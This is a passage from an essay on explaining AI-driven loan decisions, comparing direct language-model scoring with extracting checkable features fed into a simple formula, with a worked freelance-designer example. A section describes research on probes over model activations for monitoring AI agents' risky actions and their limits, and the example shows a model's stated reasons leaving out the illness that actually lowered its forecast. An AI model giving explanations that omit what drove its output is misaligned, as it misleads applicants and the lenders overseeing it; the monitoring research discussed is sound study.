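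Barlier and Skrlj describe the result as a fully transparent audit trail. For one review that the system predicted readers would find helpful, the SHAP values were 0.36 for the reviewer's engagement with ideas, 0.18 for a deep inspection of the book and 0.09 for the five-star rating. But this trail begins only after the extraction, so it doesn't explain why GPT-4.1-nano classified the inspection as deep. The predictor was also a combination of many decision trees, so explaining its output required SHAP values.

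The unexplained step matters most when a feature is a judgement. A model that rates an applicant's "financial discipline" might give her a low rating because it predicts she will default for some unrelated reason. The formula would then treat that forecast as a measure of her discipline. This is less likely with facts, such as how many months she had income, and a person can check those.

A readable feature may also be unfair. The most influential feature for the programming questions was the spelling and capitalisation of the title. The same method might well select spelling in loan applicants' letters, which could disadvantage immigrants and people with dyslexia. The bank could at least see the feature and remove it.

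Extracted features can also provide the kind of information that the EU court suggested. Balek, Sýkora and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based feature generation from text for interpretable machine learning*, had a language model label scientific abstracts for qualities such as novelty and replicability. They report that these features predicted about as well as an embedding of 768 values, although there were far fewer of them and people could read them. They also derived what-if rules from the labels. According to one rule, a draft of their own abstract would be more likely to get a top rating if its novelty and replicability were higher. They then proposed rewording the abstract to emphasise what was new, which could change the label without changing the research. Loan applicants could reword their letters in the same way, so a bank would need to confirm important facts from other documents.

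A language model can also write code that makes the predictions or prepares the data for them. In 2023 Noah Hollmann and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of 14 datasets and had it write short programs that calculated new columns from the existing ones. Adding these columns raised the average AUROC from 0.798 to 0.822. Once the program is written, the language model takes no part in individual predictions, so why it wrote the program that way doesn't affect how an applicant's columns are calculated. The study's final predictions came from a neural network, though, so a lender that owes people reasons would have to put the columns into a simple formula instead.

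A lender with ordinary loan records may lose no accuracy by giving up a language model's direct scores. AlMarri and colleagues tested three small language models on 79,200 past loans. The best had an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.73 for LightGBM, another method that combines decision trees. Combining the two gave 0.70, still below LightGBM alone. But LightGBM had learned from about 317,000 other loans, and the language models were given no examples. A new lender without such records couldn't train LightGBM and might have more use for a language model.

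A lender without outcome data could instead make decisions with a surrogate formula, fitted to the language model's predictions. The formula's weights would then explain each decision exactly, even if the formula only roughly imitated the language model. But the formula that Han and colleagues fitted to GPT-4's replies overestimated heart risk, so a hospital would have to correct it with real outcomes before using it. A surrogate can also inherit biases, such as GPT-4's adjustment for Black patients, but a reader can find that adjustment in the formula and delete it.

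Finally, the model can advise while an employee decides. If the employee really decides, Article 22 may not apply, and the reasons the bank owes are the employee's own. But the clinicians in Jabbour's study often followed bad advice, and a loan officer who does the same may sincerely cite the applicant's debts when the real reason was the forecast. The bank could reduce this risk by having the officer record a decision before seeing the forecast. It could then compare that decision with the final one to see how often the forecast changed the officer's mind.

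### Monitoring the model's internals

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Barclays researchers Tatsat and Shater (2025) explored using sparse features from the activations of one of Google's Gemma models to flag biased wording in loan applications. They wrote biased sentences, identified the features these activated, and measured what share of the active features in other texts came from that set. The share was 0.41 for a sentence that called a single mother with irregular income high-risk, and 0.25 for one that mentioned only income and debts.

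They published only five examples, and the gap between biased and neutral sentences was not large. A sentence about a stable job and a good credit score had a share of 0.28, while the lowest share among the flagged sentences was 0.36. The method also detects bias in a text rather than in a decision. A model could give women lower scores even if the file contained no biased sentences.

Tatsat and Shater's later paper, *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), concerns AI agents, which use tools to do things such as place a trade. The researchers trained probes on activations recorded from two open models just before each step. The probes estimated whether the agent needed a tool and how risky its next action was, so that a bank could allow the action, review it or block it. Probes on raw activations predicted better, but the researchers preferred probes on sparse features because a reviewer can see which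 features caused a warning. They acknowledge that their tests show which features affect the probe's estimates, not which ones cause the agent's action.

Mannix (2026), in *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue*, describes the system as a research setup. Fomin, David and LeVi, in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, report three negative results with similar methods and warn that a probe may describe the model's situation rather than anticipate its actions.

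A monitor of this kind might help a bank choose which loan forecasts need human review. But it couldn't supply the reasons for refusing a loan, because an applicant can't check or dispute a claim that a feature labelled "financial risk" was active.

### One loan application, two designs

Suppose that in July a freelance designer applies for an €8,000 loan. Her form lists an income of €30,000, existing repayments that take up 35% of it, and one late payment. In a letter, she explains that she became self-employed after an illness and adds, "Clients paid me in January, March and June. A smaller job also paid me in April and May."

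In the direct design, the bank puts the form and the letter into a prompt and asks for the probability that she will repay, with a brief explanation. The bank lends if the probability is at least 80%. The model returns 71% and lists her debts, her irregular income and the late payment as reasons. To check these reasons, the bank changes one detail at a time and runs each version twenty times.

| Change to the application | Typical forecast |
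|---|---|
| None | 71% |
| Repayments take 25% of her income | 74% |
| Clients paid her in all six months | 82% |
| No late payment | 72% |
| No mention of the illness | 78% |

The bank can give irregular income as a reason with some confidence, because a regular income would have led to approval. The late payment hardly affected the forecast. The applicant's illness lowered it by seven points, more than her debts did, but was missing from the model's explanation. An American lender can't leave out a principal reason, and both European and American law restrict the use of health information in such decisions anyway.

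The bank found this problem only because someone thought to test for it. It can't test every phrase in the letter and every combination of phrases, so it can't be sure that its list of reasons is complete. The applicant also can't tell whether her sentence about April and May affected the model's prediction, because "irregular income" would sound reasonable either way.

In the extraction design, the language model reads the letter only to count the months from January to June in which clients paid her, and must quote the text it relied on. It records three months and quotes the sentence about January, March and June. A formula then calculates her score:

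score = 60 + 0.5 × income in thousands of euros − 0.8 × repayments as a percentage of income − 5 × late payments + 4 × months with income

Her score is 60 + 15 − 28 − 5 + 12 = 54, and the bank requires 60. The average applicant scores 77. The table divides the 23-point difference among the four factors.

| Factor | Her value | Average | Effect on her score | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
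| Months with income | 3 | 5.5 | −10 | Her letter and bank statements |
| Repayments | 35% | 25% | −8 | Her loan agreements |
| Late payments | 1 | 0.4 | −3 | Her credit file |
| Income | €30,000 | €34,000 | −2 | Her tax return |

The bank can tell her that the main reasons were too few months with income and high repayments. This follows the method in the American commentary. For a formula like this one, the effects are also SHAP values measured from the average applicant. The bank can add that two more months with income, or repayments of no more than 27.5% of her income, would have led to approval.

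When she reads the quotation, she notices that the model missed the next sentence. With the correct count of five months, her score rises to 62 and the bank approves the loan. Nobody needed to find out why the model missed the sentence. The formula has no term for her illness, so the illness could have affected the score only by distorting the count, and anyone can check the count against the letter.

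This design can miss relevant information. If her letter had mentioned a signed contract for the next two years, the formula would have ignored it, while the direct score might have given it sensible weight. The bank could add a term for signed contracts, but it can't anticipate everything applicants might write. An accurate reason can also be unfair. Someone returning from parental leave would have few months with income too, and could reasonably argue that the bank shouldn't count that against her.
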